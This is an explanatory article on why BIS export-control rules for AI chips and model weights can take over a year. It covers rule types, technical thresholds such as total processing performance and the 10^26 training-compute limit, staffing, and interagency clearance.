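# Why a US Commerce Department rule on AI chips or models can take more than a year

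## The Bureau of Industry and Security and the steps a rule passes through

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which goods, software and technology need government permission to leave the country. Most of its work concerns "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and advanced AI chips are now among the most important of them. BIS writes its controls as rules. Some take more than a year, which is a common complaint, but others take only weeks, and any explanation of the delays has to account for both. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and the rule that removed most of the scheme came out 18 months later, in November 2026. By contrast, BIS's *News and Updates* page lists a rule that eased chip sales to China in January 2026, about five weeks after President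 Trump announced the policy.

BIS draws most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act gives the President power to regulate exports and assigns most of that work to Commerce, which carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include the Commerce Control List, a long catalogue of controlled items. BIS has a small staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024. Only 218 of those were in Export Administration, the branch that issues the regulations and reviews license applications, compared with 217 in 2013.

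### How an exporter looks up a chip

An export license is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. BIS says most US commercial exports don't need one. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

For concreteness, suppose a US company has an order for Nvidia H200 chips from a data center operator in Malaysia. The company starts with the item. It looks for the chip's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that BIS assigns by type of product and technical parameters. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. (An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the list gets the label EAR99 and usually ships without a license.)

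Next comes the destination. For most items the exporter reads the ECCN entry together with a table of countries, as BIS explains in the EAR's own instructions. AI chips have their own list of destinations, and Malaysia joined it on November 19, 2026. On that day BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), called the remote access rule from here on, added a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. (The rule's text has "SI", for super intelligence, where a reader would expect "AI". An executive order changed the government's term.)

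Then the exporter looks at the buyer. If the data center's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, the Malaysian requirement does not apply, provided the exporter files certain reports. If the parent is in China, the exporter needs a license wherever the chips are going, as it did before November. The exporter also has to check the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom exports need a special license.

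The last question is how the chips will be used. Even when the buyer looks harmless, the exporter needs a license if it knows that the data center will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of computing power, summed over all the chips involved.

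If any of these answers triggers a license requirement, the company checks whether a license exception covers the sale. If none does, BIS directs the company to apply for a license. BIS then reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and has 90 days to decide it or refer it to the President.

### Why BIS has to publish a rule

Every answer in that example comes from a particular line in the EAR, such as a performance figure, a list of countries, or a clause about parent companies. To change an answer, BIS has to issue a rule that changes the line. Most of a rule is explanation, but its operative part is a set of instructions for amending the Code of Federal Regulations.

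The January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is a short example at six pages. Its policy is simple, which is to let approved customers in China buy the H200 and similar chips. BIS had previously reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. The rule replaced this with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 units of processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. To make the change, BIS had to rewrite a paragraph in one part of the EAR and amend a second part that would otherwise have contradicted it. BIS also added a list to a third part of things the applicant must certify, such as that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of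 its shipments to US customers.

BIS has tried something close to changing a rule by announcement alone. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This was the worldwide licensing scheme mentioned above, and it also contained the first control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. In May 2025 Commerce said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and Commerce itself had told GAO that it remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

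The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule even though nobody was enforcing it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. According to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, exporters also asked BIS whether an older requirement, covering companies with headquarters in China, still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from one section of the EAR to another, so it was unclear whether ignoring the new rule meant ignoring the old requirement too. BIS had to issue guidance to confirm that the requirement still applied. In November 2025, by contrast, BIS suspended a different rule for a year by publishing a final rule, BIS (2025), and there was no comparable doubt about what the EAR required.

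Still, the press release had a practical effect, since BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. An announcement can loosen a control this way because the agency is only promising not to enforce it, but an announcement can't tighten a control. If the EAR requires no license for a chip, a company that ships it without one has broken no regulation, whatever an official may have said in a speech. The main way around this is the "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on the companies it names without BIS first publishing a rule. To bind every exporter, BIS normally has to publish a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, whose official edition gives the public legal notice.

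### Proposed, interim final and final rules

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires them to publish a draft rule and take public comments before issuing a binding one. ECRA exempts export controls from these notice-and-comment requirements and from the act's provisions on judicial review. An earlier export statute had the same exemption, but its *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section in the U.S. Code also stated that Congress intended new controls to appear in draft first "to the extent practicable". ECRA's exemption has no such statement, though the President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before the EAR change.

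BIS can therefore choose among three forms of rule. A proposed rule is a draft for public comment, and it binds no one until BIS issues a final version. BIS issued a proposed rule in October 2024 for some controls on space technology and invited the public to a briefing on the draft (*Public Briefing on Revisions to Space-Related Export Controls Under Export Administration Regulations*, 2024). An interim final rule can take effect before anyone has commented, and BIS may revise it afterwards. A final rule takes effect with no further round of comments planned.

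Despite its name, an interim final rule binds exporters just as a final rule does. BIS can also issue a final rule without first taking public comments, as it did with its January 2026 rule on the H200.

BIS has preferred interim final rules for the big chip controls. It used them in October 2022 for the first broad control on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, in October 2023 for the two rules that revised it, and again for the AI Diffusion Rule and the remote access rule. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024), BIS's main reason was to prevent stockpiling. A published draft would show Chinese buyers exactly which chips to order and give them months to do it. This is a good reason to avoid publishing a draft when BIS is tightening a control, but a much weaker one when it is loosening one. Companies told GAO that the practice left them no time to understand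 the rules or point out unintended consequences, and some wanted BIS to return to proposed rules.

### The steps in order

No single public document sets out the whole path of a BIS rule. GAO's account of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules covers most of it, and the published rules supply some of the rest. In the usual order, the steps are:

1. Decision to act: the White House or the leadership of Commerce decides that a control should change, and gives BIS an instruction that may or may not be public.
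2. Drafting: BIS staff write the amendments to the EAR, together with a preamble that explains them.
3. Consultation: other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State, give BIS technical advice and objections, which it works into a revised draft.
4. Assessment: BIS estimates what the rule will do to security, trade and paperwork, and prints some of the result in the preamble (in January 2026, an estimate of 100 more license applications a year).
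5. Legal review: government lawyers check that a statute supports the rule, and the preamble then cites that authority.
6. OIRA review: the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, reviews any rule it considers "significant" for its economic effect or policy importance, and produces either a cleared draft or a request for changes.
7. Publication: the Office of the Federal Register puts the rule on public display and prints it, usually some days later.
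8. Comments: companies and other members of the public write to BIS, which may answer them in a later rule.

The legal review step does not appear in GAO's account. BIS's rules cite their authority section by section, which is good evidence that lawyers review them but does not show when or for how long. BIS also does not always draft the rules itself. GAO lists Commerce as the only department that drafts export control rules, but the press release for the remote access rule, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy.

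The steps are also less orderly than their numbering suggests. Consultation happens at least twice. BIS asks other departments for expertise while it is drafting, and then the budget office sends the finished draft to six of them (Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury) for review. An objection at that stage can restart the drafting, the assessment and the legal work. Comments on a proposed rule come before the binding version, while comments on an interim final rule come after it and feed into the next rule. BIS answered some of the comments on its October 2022 rule in the rules of October 2023, and some of the comments on those in April 2024. In October 2024 it was still reading the rest. Because the steps overlap, adding up their lengths doesn't give the length of the whole process.

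### Three clocks

How long a rule took depends on which start date is used, but the end date here is always the date of publication in the Federal Register. BIS often releases the text a few days earlier (the October 2022 rule came out on October 7 and appeared in the Register on October 13), and exporters sometimes get longer to comply. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but most of its requirements had a compliance date of May 15.

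The time a rule takes can usefully be measured from three starting points: the first work on the rule, the first public announcement, and the day OIRA receives the draft.

OIRA's review is the stage best covered by public records, because the budget office posts the dates on a website. The site showed, for example, that BIS submitted a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, as the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted the next day. The site gives little beyond the dates, and Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) found no explanation there for the withdrawal. The dates also don't cover anything that happens before BIS has a draft to send.

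The date a rule is announced doesn't reliably show when the work on it takes place. The national security adviser gave a speech in September 2022 that BIS later called a preview of the October 2022 rule, but drafting had already been going on for months. Commerce announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but it had still not taken the steps needed to carry it out, according to GAO's decision, which draws on a letter Commerce sent in January 2026. Counting from the announcement therefore makes the October 2022 rule look quicker than it was, and for the rescission it includes time when no work was being done.

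Measuring from the first work on a rule would best show how long it takes to make, but that starting point has the worst records. For the October 2022 rule, the only evidence GAO gives is what BIS officials remembered. They said they began in "spring 2022" and used information received from the National Security Council in January 2022, as well as public comments on emerging technology that BIS had collected in 2018. The rule took roughly six months counting from the spring, or nine counting from the January information. Counting from the 2018 comments would make it four years, but that seems too early a start, since BIS gathered them for a much broader purpose.

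## Drafting the technical text

When BIS began work on the October 2022 rule that spring, it already had the public comments from 2018 and the National Security Council's information from January. According to GAO, BIS supplemented its own technical expertise with help from other agencies, including Energy Department officials who specialize in advanced semiconductors. It also consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government representatives, about how to limit disruption to the market, and it asked experts in agencies and companies where to set the technical limits. BIS avoided a public draft for fear of stockpiling, so it could consult only a small part of the industry, and companies later complained to GAO that it had not consulted enough.

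In July 2022 Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, told Congress that he was reviewing policy toward China. He later described the chip export rule that BIS released on October 7 as part of that review. BIS's Regulatory Policy team had become hard to reach by late September, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), and the firm learned on October 7 that the rule was the reason. At a think tank event that month, Estevez called the rule "very, very complex", and possibly a BIS record (CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022)). Exporters seem to have found it complex too. By October 13 they had sent BIS more than 100 written questions, as Kendler (2022), the official in charge of Export Administration, told them at a public briefing.

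About six months is fast for a rule of this kind, but BIS had to rewrite much of the text a year later, mostly the technical parts.

### Turning a concern into a number

BIS was worried that China would use advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. An exporter can't tell from a chip how it will be used, so BIS has to find a measurable property that exporters can check before shipping and that corresponds reasonably well to the risk of these uses. It then has to set a threshold for that property.

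In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule itself, there were two such properties: how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep passing results to each other. A chip fell under the new ECCN 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

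- trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation = 4,800 or more
- data transfer to and from other chips, leaving out working memory = 600 gigabytes per second or more

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend heavily on which length the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying the count by the bit length offsets this difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8) or 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16).

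BIS then had to specify how to count a chip's operations. Under its technical notes, the exporter must assume that every part of the chip is working at once and use the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip can skip the zeros in "sparse" data, where many of the numbers are zero, the exporter must still use the figure for ordinary dense data. Unusual designs, such as analog chips and chips that compute with light, have separate formulas. For some of these, a unit that updates its output from N inputs counts as performing 2N − 1 operations.

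BIS's detailed text did not define the word "operations", and one commenter pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition either. Another asked whether the phrase "bit-manipulation operations" would cover the chips inside network routers, which BIS had not intended. GAO heard a complaint that two engineers could interpret the same part of the rules in completely different ways. BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the calculation, but instead rewrote the text with help from its advisory committee.

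### How the A800 and H800 stayed outside the control

A bigger problem was the word "both". A chip that missed either condition was outside ECCN 3A090, however far it exceeded the other one. Nvidia's best AI chips at the time were the A100 and the H100, and the company made modified versions of them for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips. The think tank CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives these figures:

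| Chip | Modified version of | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Share of the 600 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 400 | 67% |
| H800 | H100 | 300 | 50% |

At these speeds, 3A090 did not cover the chips whatever their computing power, so Nvidia could leave it well above 4,800 and still sell them to ordinary Chinese customers without a license under that entry. Sales for a supercomputer, or to certain listed companies, could still need one. This was legal and predictable. Estevez had said at the October 2022 event that of course people would try to get around the rule.

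CSIS argues that in the 2022 rule, BIS underestimated how far a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though inefficiently. It also argues that BIS put too much weight on connection speed, because manufacturers could easily get around that limit by understating the speed or selling chips with a "configurable" speed that the customer raises later. The point about understating seems fair, since BIS's notes relied on the manufacturer's own claims. The point about configurable chips is weaker, because BIS had written the control to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher speed, which included any chip the buyer could raise to that speed.

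Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would "control it the very next day", but BIS took a year to replace the threshold. When a threshold is precise, designers know exactly what to aim for, and that seems hard to avoid. A vaguer standard, such as "chips useful for training advanced AI", would give them less to aim for, but exporters couldn't tell whether they need a license.

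### The October 2023 replacements

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) changed both measures. BIS replaced the first with "total processing performance", which is still roughly trillions of operations per second times bit length, but with a clearer method of counting. It dropped the connection speed and added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. (BIS's reply to one commenter says that it kept the connection speed. The new thresholds in the same document don't include it, and National Law Review (2023) also reads the rule as having removed it. In a document this complicated, even the explanation can be wrong.)

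The new control has two levels, and a chip belongs to a level if it passes either of that level's tests:

| Part of ECCN 3A090 | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

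A data-center chip in 3A090.a needs a license for China. BIS created a license exception for chips in 3A090.b, under which the exporter notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer.

For concreteness, take an invented data-center chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 800 square millimeters of silicon. Its total processing performance is 300 × 16 = 4,800 and its performance density is 4,800 / 800 = 6, so it passes both tests for 3A090.a. Now consider three ways its designer might try to escape:

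- Cut the chip in half. Each half has a performance of 2,400 on 400 square millimeters, so the density is still 6. Each half remains in 3A090.a. BIS added the density test for this case, because a customer could otherwise buy twice as many small chips and end up with the same computing power.
- Keep the full area but disable half the computing units. The performance is 2,400 and the density is 3, which puts the chip in 3A090.b.
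- Disable slightly more, so that the performance is 2,300. The density is now about 2.9, and the chip is outside both levels.

So a designer can still aim for just under the limit in the 2023 text, but must give up more than half of the chip's computing power to do it. Under the 2022 text, a slower connection was enough.

BIS also had to avoid restricting too many ordinary gaming chips, which keep improving and would increasingly exceed a fixed threshold. It therefore excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a total processing performance below 4,800. Such chips at or above 4,800 remain controlled but are eligible for the license exception.

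The 4,800 threshold has not risen as chips have improved. Estevez said in 2022 that he expected to keep it there. This was deliberate, because the White House no longer aimed to stay just a couple of generations ahead and wanted as large a lead as possible. Within a few years, high-end chips were far above the threshold. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule gave many countries a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. That is about 15,800 per chip, more than three times the 2022 threshold. A year later, BIS set a limit of 21,000 for the chips it would consider for China.

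On June 20, 2023, more than eight months after the first rule, BIS officials told an advisory committee that they were working on the follow-up "day-in and day-out" but had not yet sent it to other agencies. BIS had originally planned to finish in March. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Working 'Day-In and Day-Out'*, the officials blamed the delay on the number of people involved and the need to deal with every public comment. They were also studying license applications under the first rule and discussing what to do about workarounds, including Chinese companies renting access to chips. BIS released the new rules on October 17, just under four months later. The work inside BIS therefore took about twice as long as everything that came after it, although those eight months include the public comment period.

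### A threshold for AI models

Chip makers publish technical specifications for their products, but BIS had no standard measure of how dangerous a model is when it decided to control model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. A model that is good at chemistry might help someone build a weapon, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that danger, and test results depend on which test is used and how hard the tester tries.

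BIS used the amount of computation in training instead. Its new ECCN, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the models were "closed-weight", meaning their developers don't publish the weights. According to Perkins Coie, BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It is also practical to use, because developers can count the operations, and estimate the total before training starts, without having to agree with BIS on a test.

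A computation threshold can go out of date because the relation between computation and capability keeps changing. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models in January 2025, so the control covered no existing model. But a developer could close that gap by using twice as many chips or training for twice as long. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same performance from fewer operations, so a model could stay below 10^26 while being more capable than the ones BIS had in mind. Raising the threshold would leave more room for growth in computation, but it would also let more of these capable models escape the control.

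BIS tried to let the threshold rise without a new rule by tying it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the rule did not control. It exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, because there is little point in restricting a closed model that is no better than a free one. But somebody still has to estimate how many operations a match would take.

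Developers can also take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. For these models, the control applied only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Suppose the open model took 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer could add up to 10^26 more, at which point the total is 4 × 10^26 and the added part is exactly 25%. (The two limits meet at a total of 10^26, where 25% is 2.5 × 10^25, so for larger models only the percentage matters.)

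BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is no practical experience of how well any of this would have worked.

### Edits elsewhere in the regulations

In January 2023, BIS extended the October 2022 controls to one more destination, Macau. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, took nine pages of the Federal Register and listed eight parts of the EAR for amendment, because a control on a chip depends on many provisions besides the entry describing the chip, and these must all be consistent.

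The October 2022 rule shows what these provisions are. The software and technical knowledge for making a chip have their own ECCNs, so BIS had to amend those or write new ones. The EAR also contain license exceptions that an exporter might use to ship the chip anyway. BIS therefore listed the few that would remain available, mainly for repairs, software updates and shipments to the US government. It created a separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers, which required a definition of "supercomputer", and the definition needed thresholds of its own: at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The limit on volume is presumably there so that computers scattered across a large site don't count as one machine.)

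US export law doesn't automatically cover chips made abroad, such as those a factory in Taiwan makes for a customer in China. BIS reaches such chips through "foreign direct product" rules, which apply the EAR to foreign-made items if the maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. In October 2022, BIS wrote two new rules of this type and expanded a third. Estevez explained that a Chinese company could then no longer have TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, manufacture the company's own advanced chip design and ship the chips back. The AI Diffusion Rule needed a similar provision for model weights, to cover models that developers trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

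It is easy to make mistakes in this kind of work. Some of the ones that BIS corrected in October 2023 were:

- A chip or computer with encryption features may belong under an encryption ECCN instead of 3A090. In 2022 BIS dealt with this through a catch-all phrase covering items elsewhere on the list that met the same performance thresholds. Companies objected that their compliance systems couldn't handle an item that had one classification but the license requirements of another. BIS replaced the phrase with a new paragraph, labeled ".z", in each of nine ECCNs.
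- BIS accidentally put a national security control on technology for computers containing the new chips. By one commenter's account, sharing that technology then needed authorization for every country except Canada. BIS agreed that it had not intended this.
- BIS controlled the technology for using a computer with an advanced chip inside, but not the technology for using the chip itself. It agreed that this went too far and added an exclusion.

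The 2022 rule also caused confusion with an ordinary word. It restricted Americans from giving "support" to advanced chip factories in China, and companies couldn't tell who was covered. Estevez said within weeks that he "was not trying to go after the billing clerk". BIS posted clarifications in January 2023 and added an exclusion for administrative and clerical work to the EAR that October.

These errors lasted up to a year, and some made companies get licenses that BIS had never meant to require. More time for drafting might have prevented them, but BIS said that even a six-month delay in the rule taking effect would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. Whether avoiding that delay was worth the errors depends on how much those buyers would have bought, which BIS did not estimate.

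### Who writes the rules

The drafters work in BIS's Regulatory Policy Division. Its size is hard to establish because GAO's staffing figures count it within Export Administration, which also includes the licensing officers, who review applications under existing rules. A long queue for licenses is not evidence that rules are slow to write, though people often confuse the two groups when they discuss delays at BIS.

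BIS's workload has grown for both its licensing officers and the staff who draft its rules. License applications rose by 53% between fiscal years 2013 and 2023, to 37,943, which mainly adds work for licensing officers. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465 a year, and because BIS publishes these as rules, they more directly take drafters' time away from chip controls. The controls on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine did the same. However, requests for BIS to classify a product fell by a third.

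Export Administration got almost no new positions for this work. BIS as a whole gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024, but 104 went to a new office that deals with foreign threats to communications technology, and most of the rest went to enforcement. GAO also found that BIS had not done a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016.

Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reports a Bloomberg analysis that found BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. This figure is for the whole bureau, including enforcement agents. GAO's numbers are consistent with this. At the end of fiscal year 2024, BIS had 585 funded positions and 52 vacancies, which leaves 533 people, and 101 is 19% of 533.

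Bloomberg also found turnover of nearly 20% among rulemaking and licensing staff. This figure is more relevant here, but it combines the two groups and may include people whom BIS has since replaced. Tom's Hardware says that BIS has lost a fifth of its licensing staff, which doesn't follow from the figures it cites. The clearest sign of strain in its article is also about licenses. The average application took 76 days in the first half of 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and sources told Bloomberg that the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, was insisting on examining nearly every application himself.

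The best evidence on rule writing comes from two export lawyers at Gibson Dunn. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026) report that senior career officials have left, taking their expertise and institutional memory with them, and that BIS is issuing fewer new rules and now prefers shorter, less technical ones. They expect this to continue "by choice or necessity", which leaves open how much the departures caused it. An administration that wants less regulation and uses export controls as leverage in trade talks might issue fewer rules even with a full staff.

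Staff experience probably matters more than staff numbers. Export Administration produced the October 2022 rule in roughly six months without lasting staff growth. A depleted team can still write a rule like the January 2026 one on the H200, because that rule reused an existing BIS measure, total processing performance, with a new limit. Designing a new measure and finding every paragraph of the EAR that has to change with it would be much harder without the people who did this in 2022 and 2023.

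## Consultation with other departments

Before BIS publishes a rule, other departments review the draft and can object to it. For the October 2023 rules, consultation, White House review and final corrections all took place in the last four months before release, so consultation must have been short. Other rules have spent much longer with the departments. BIS can't easily predict how long consultation will take, because no law sets a deadline for departments to respond.

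### Who sees a draft

ECRA, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), requires the Secretary of Commerce to act "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. This requirement covers most of what a chip rule does, including changes to the list of controlled items, new license requirements and new exceptions. It also includes the heads of other agencies "as appropriate", so the executive branch can decide who else to consult.

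For the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 it asked three more departments. The table combines the act's text with GAO's account of the six reviewers:

| Department | Does ECRA name it? | Does it also review license applications? | Offices with a role in the chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Yes | Yes | Defense Technology Security Administration, among others |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | National Nuclear Security Administration, Office of Science, national laboratories |
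| State | Yes | Yes | Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation |
| Homeland Security | No | No | Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement |
| Justice | No | No | National Security Division, U.S. attorneys' executive office |
| Treasury | No | No | Office of International Affairs |

Commerce has practical reasons to consult departments that ECRA doesn't name. Customs officers have to stop a controlled chip at a port, and prosecutors may have to prove in court that a company broke the rule.

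Commerce has to consult these departments, but ECRA doesn't require them to agree. The Secretary of Commerce could legally go ahead over the Secretary of Defense's objection, but this must be difficult in practice. Both work for the same President, and a significant rule also needs clearance from the White House budget office, which circulates the draft to other departments as well. A department with a strong objection probably has something close to a veto until someone senior overrules it.

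### What they disagree about

Some of the disagreement comes from ECRA itself. The act sets out ten policy objectives and allows Commerce to use its powers only to further all of them. One objective is to keep the United States ahead in technology, which according to the act requires competitive American companies. Others are to coordinate controls with allies and to concentrate on technologies that could pose a serious threat. An official who wants a stricter chip threshold and one who wants a looser one can therefore both cite the act.

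Former officials describe the divisions more bluntly. Stephen Coonen worked for nearly 14 years at the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon's export control office. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023), he said he resigned in 2021 in protest at BIS's "willful blindness". Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of BIS in the first Trump administration, said career officials at Commerce found it hard to switch from promoting exports to restricting them.

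Both are critics of BIS, and neither was describing a particular draft. Defense also doesn't always push for tighter controls, or Commerce for looser ones. Estevez had spent 36 years at the Defense Department before he ran BIS, and he still thought that harming chip companies too much would be a national security risk, because it could cost the country its lead in innovation.

Some drafts stall partly because departments disagree about what a rule should achieve. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech*, Nikakhtar also said that Cabinet members under Trump too often disagreed about the goal rather than about how to reach it. If two departments both want to stop China from training large AI models, their engineers can probably agree on a performance threshold, but no threshold will satisfy both if one department wants to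 keep selling the chips. To resolve such disagreements, Nikakhtar said, the President has to be clear about what he wants. Peter Harrell, who worked on international economics in the Biden White House, agreed that the President must ultimately decide, but added that the White House needs support from the assistant and under secretaries who will carry out the decision.

### Around the horn

The best description of how clearance works is in a 2012 speech to exporters by Kevin Wolf, who was then in charge of Export Administration. In the speech, which BIS posted on its website, he explained why the Obama administration was taking years to move less sensitive military items from the State Department's control list to Commerce's.

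Hundreds of experts first reviewed decades-old controls, and BIS's regulatory staff turned the results into text. "Multiple layers of policy, regulatory, and legal experts" in at least five departments then had to clear each proposed change. Wolf named Commerce, State, Defense, Homeland Security and Justice as the main ones. If anyone corrected or reconsidered anything, all of them had to review the text again. This applied even to the standard passages in the preamble that Wolf suspected most exporters skipped. BIS then published the draft, collected comments, revised the text and repeated the process.

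An invented example shows how repeated rounds of review can delay a rule. Suppose six departments read a draft at the same time, each round takes three weeks, and any request for a change triggers another round. If each department has a 10% chance of requesting a change in each round, all six accept the draft 0.9^6, or about 53%, of the time. The average number of rounds is then 1/0.53, or about 1.9, which takes a little under six weeks. If the chance of a request is 20%, all six accept only 26% of the time, and the average rises to 3.8 rounds, or more than eleven weeks. This exaggerates the effect, because real departments presumably run out of objections as the rounds go on. Still, it suggests that a draft on which departments mildly disagree can take much longer than one on which they nearly agree, even if everyone reads quickly.

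Wolf's account is an imperfect guide to other rules, because he was defending the pace of his own reform to an audience that found it slow, and because the reform was unusually complicated. It changed two departments' regulations at once, and the departments were trying to define terms in the drafts in the same way, including "specially designed", which appears more than 600 times in the EAR. BIS also published these changes as proposed rules, so every text needed clearance both before and after the public comments. An interim final rule needs clearance only once before it binds exporters.

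In June 2025, a BIS official named Mooney told an advisory committee that the rule to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule was in its "second round of interagency clearance", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025). He hoped BIS would publish the rescission "fairly soon", but the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after Commerce announced it would rescind it. Clearance took more than one round even under a different administration and for a rule that loosened controls, and an official close to the process couldn't tell how much time was left.

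Senior officials can also get involved in a rule's technical details. In CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, the transcript of a January 2025 event, Estevez recalled spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with the Commerce Secretary and the national security adviser, discussing the details of one parameter in a rule. He took this as a sign of how important the work was, but it also means that a draft may have to wait until senior officials have time to discuss it.

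The same event showed that a firm end date can speed up the process. The Biden administration had less than a week left, and BIS was issuing a rule or two a day, including the AI Diffusion Rule. Estevez said a lot of material was ready to go, and that a new team could lose months learning how to issue a rule. Much of the work on these rules must have been done earlier, so we can't infer much from that week's pace about how long they took in total. But departments can evidently finish their reviews when they would otherwise have to leave the decision to someone else.

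Consultation also sometimes produces better rules. Estevez admitted that BIS "didn't get the parameter exactly right" in October 2022, and said hardly anyone on his team had ever made a semiconductor. Commerce later set up an office to distribute chip manufacturing subsidies, whose staff included people who had. BIS consulted them, along with chip and AI companies, before choosing the 2023 measures. Because the missing expertise came from industry and elsewhere in Commerce, another round of review by other departments might not have caught the problem in the 2022 draft.

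### Licenses have deadlines

It is easy to confuse this process with the review of license applications, because Defense, Energy and State take part in both. The license process has strict time limits. Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, an executive order that still governs license reviews, set a limit for every stage:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the departments | 9 | 9 |
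| Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to exactly the 90 days that the order allows for deciding an application or referring it to the President. (Some delays don't count, such as time spent checking the buyer or waiting for a foreign government's assurances.)

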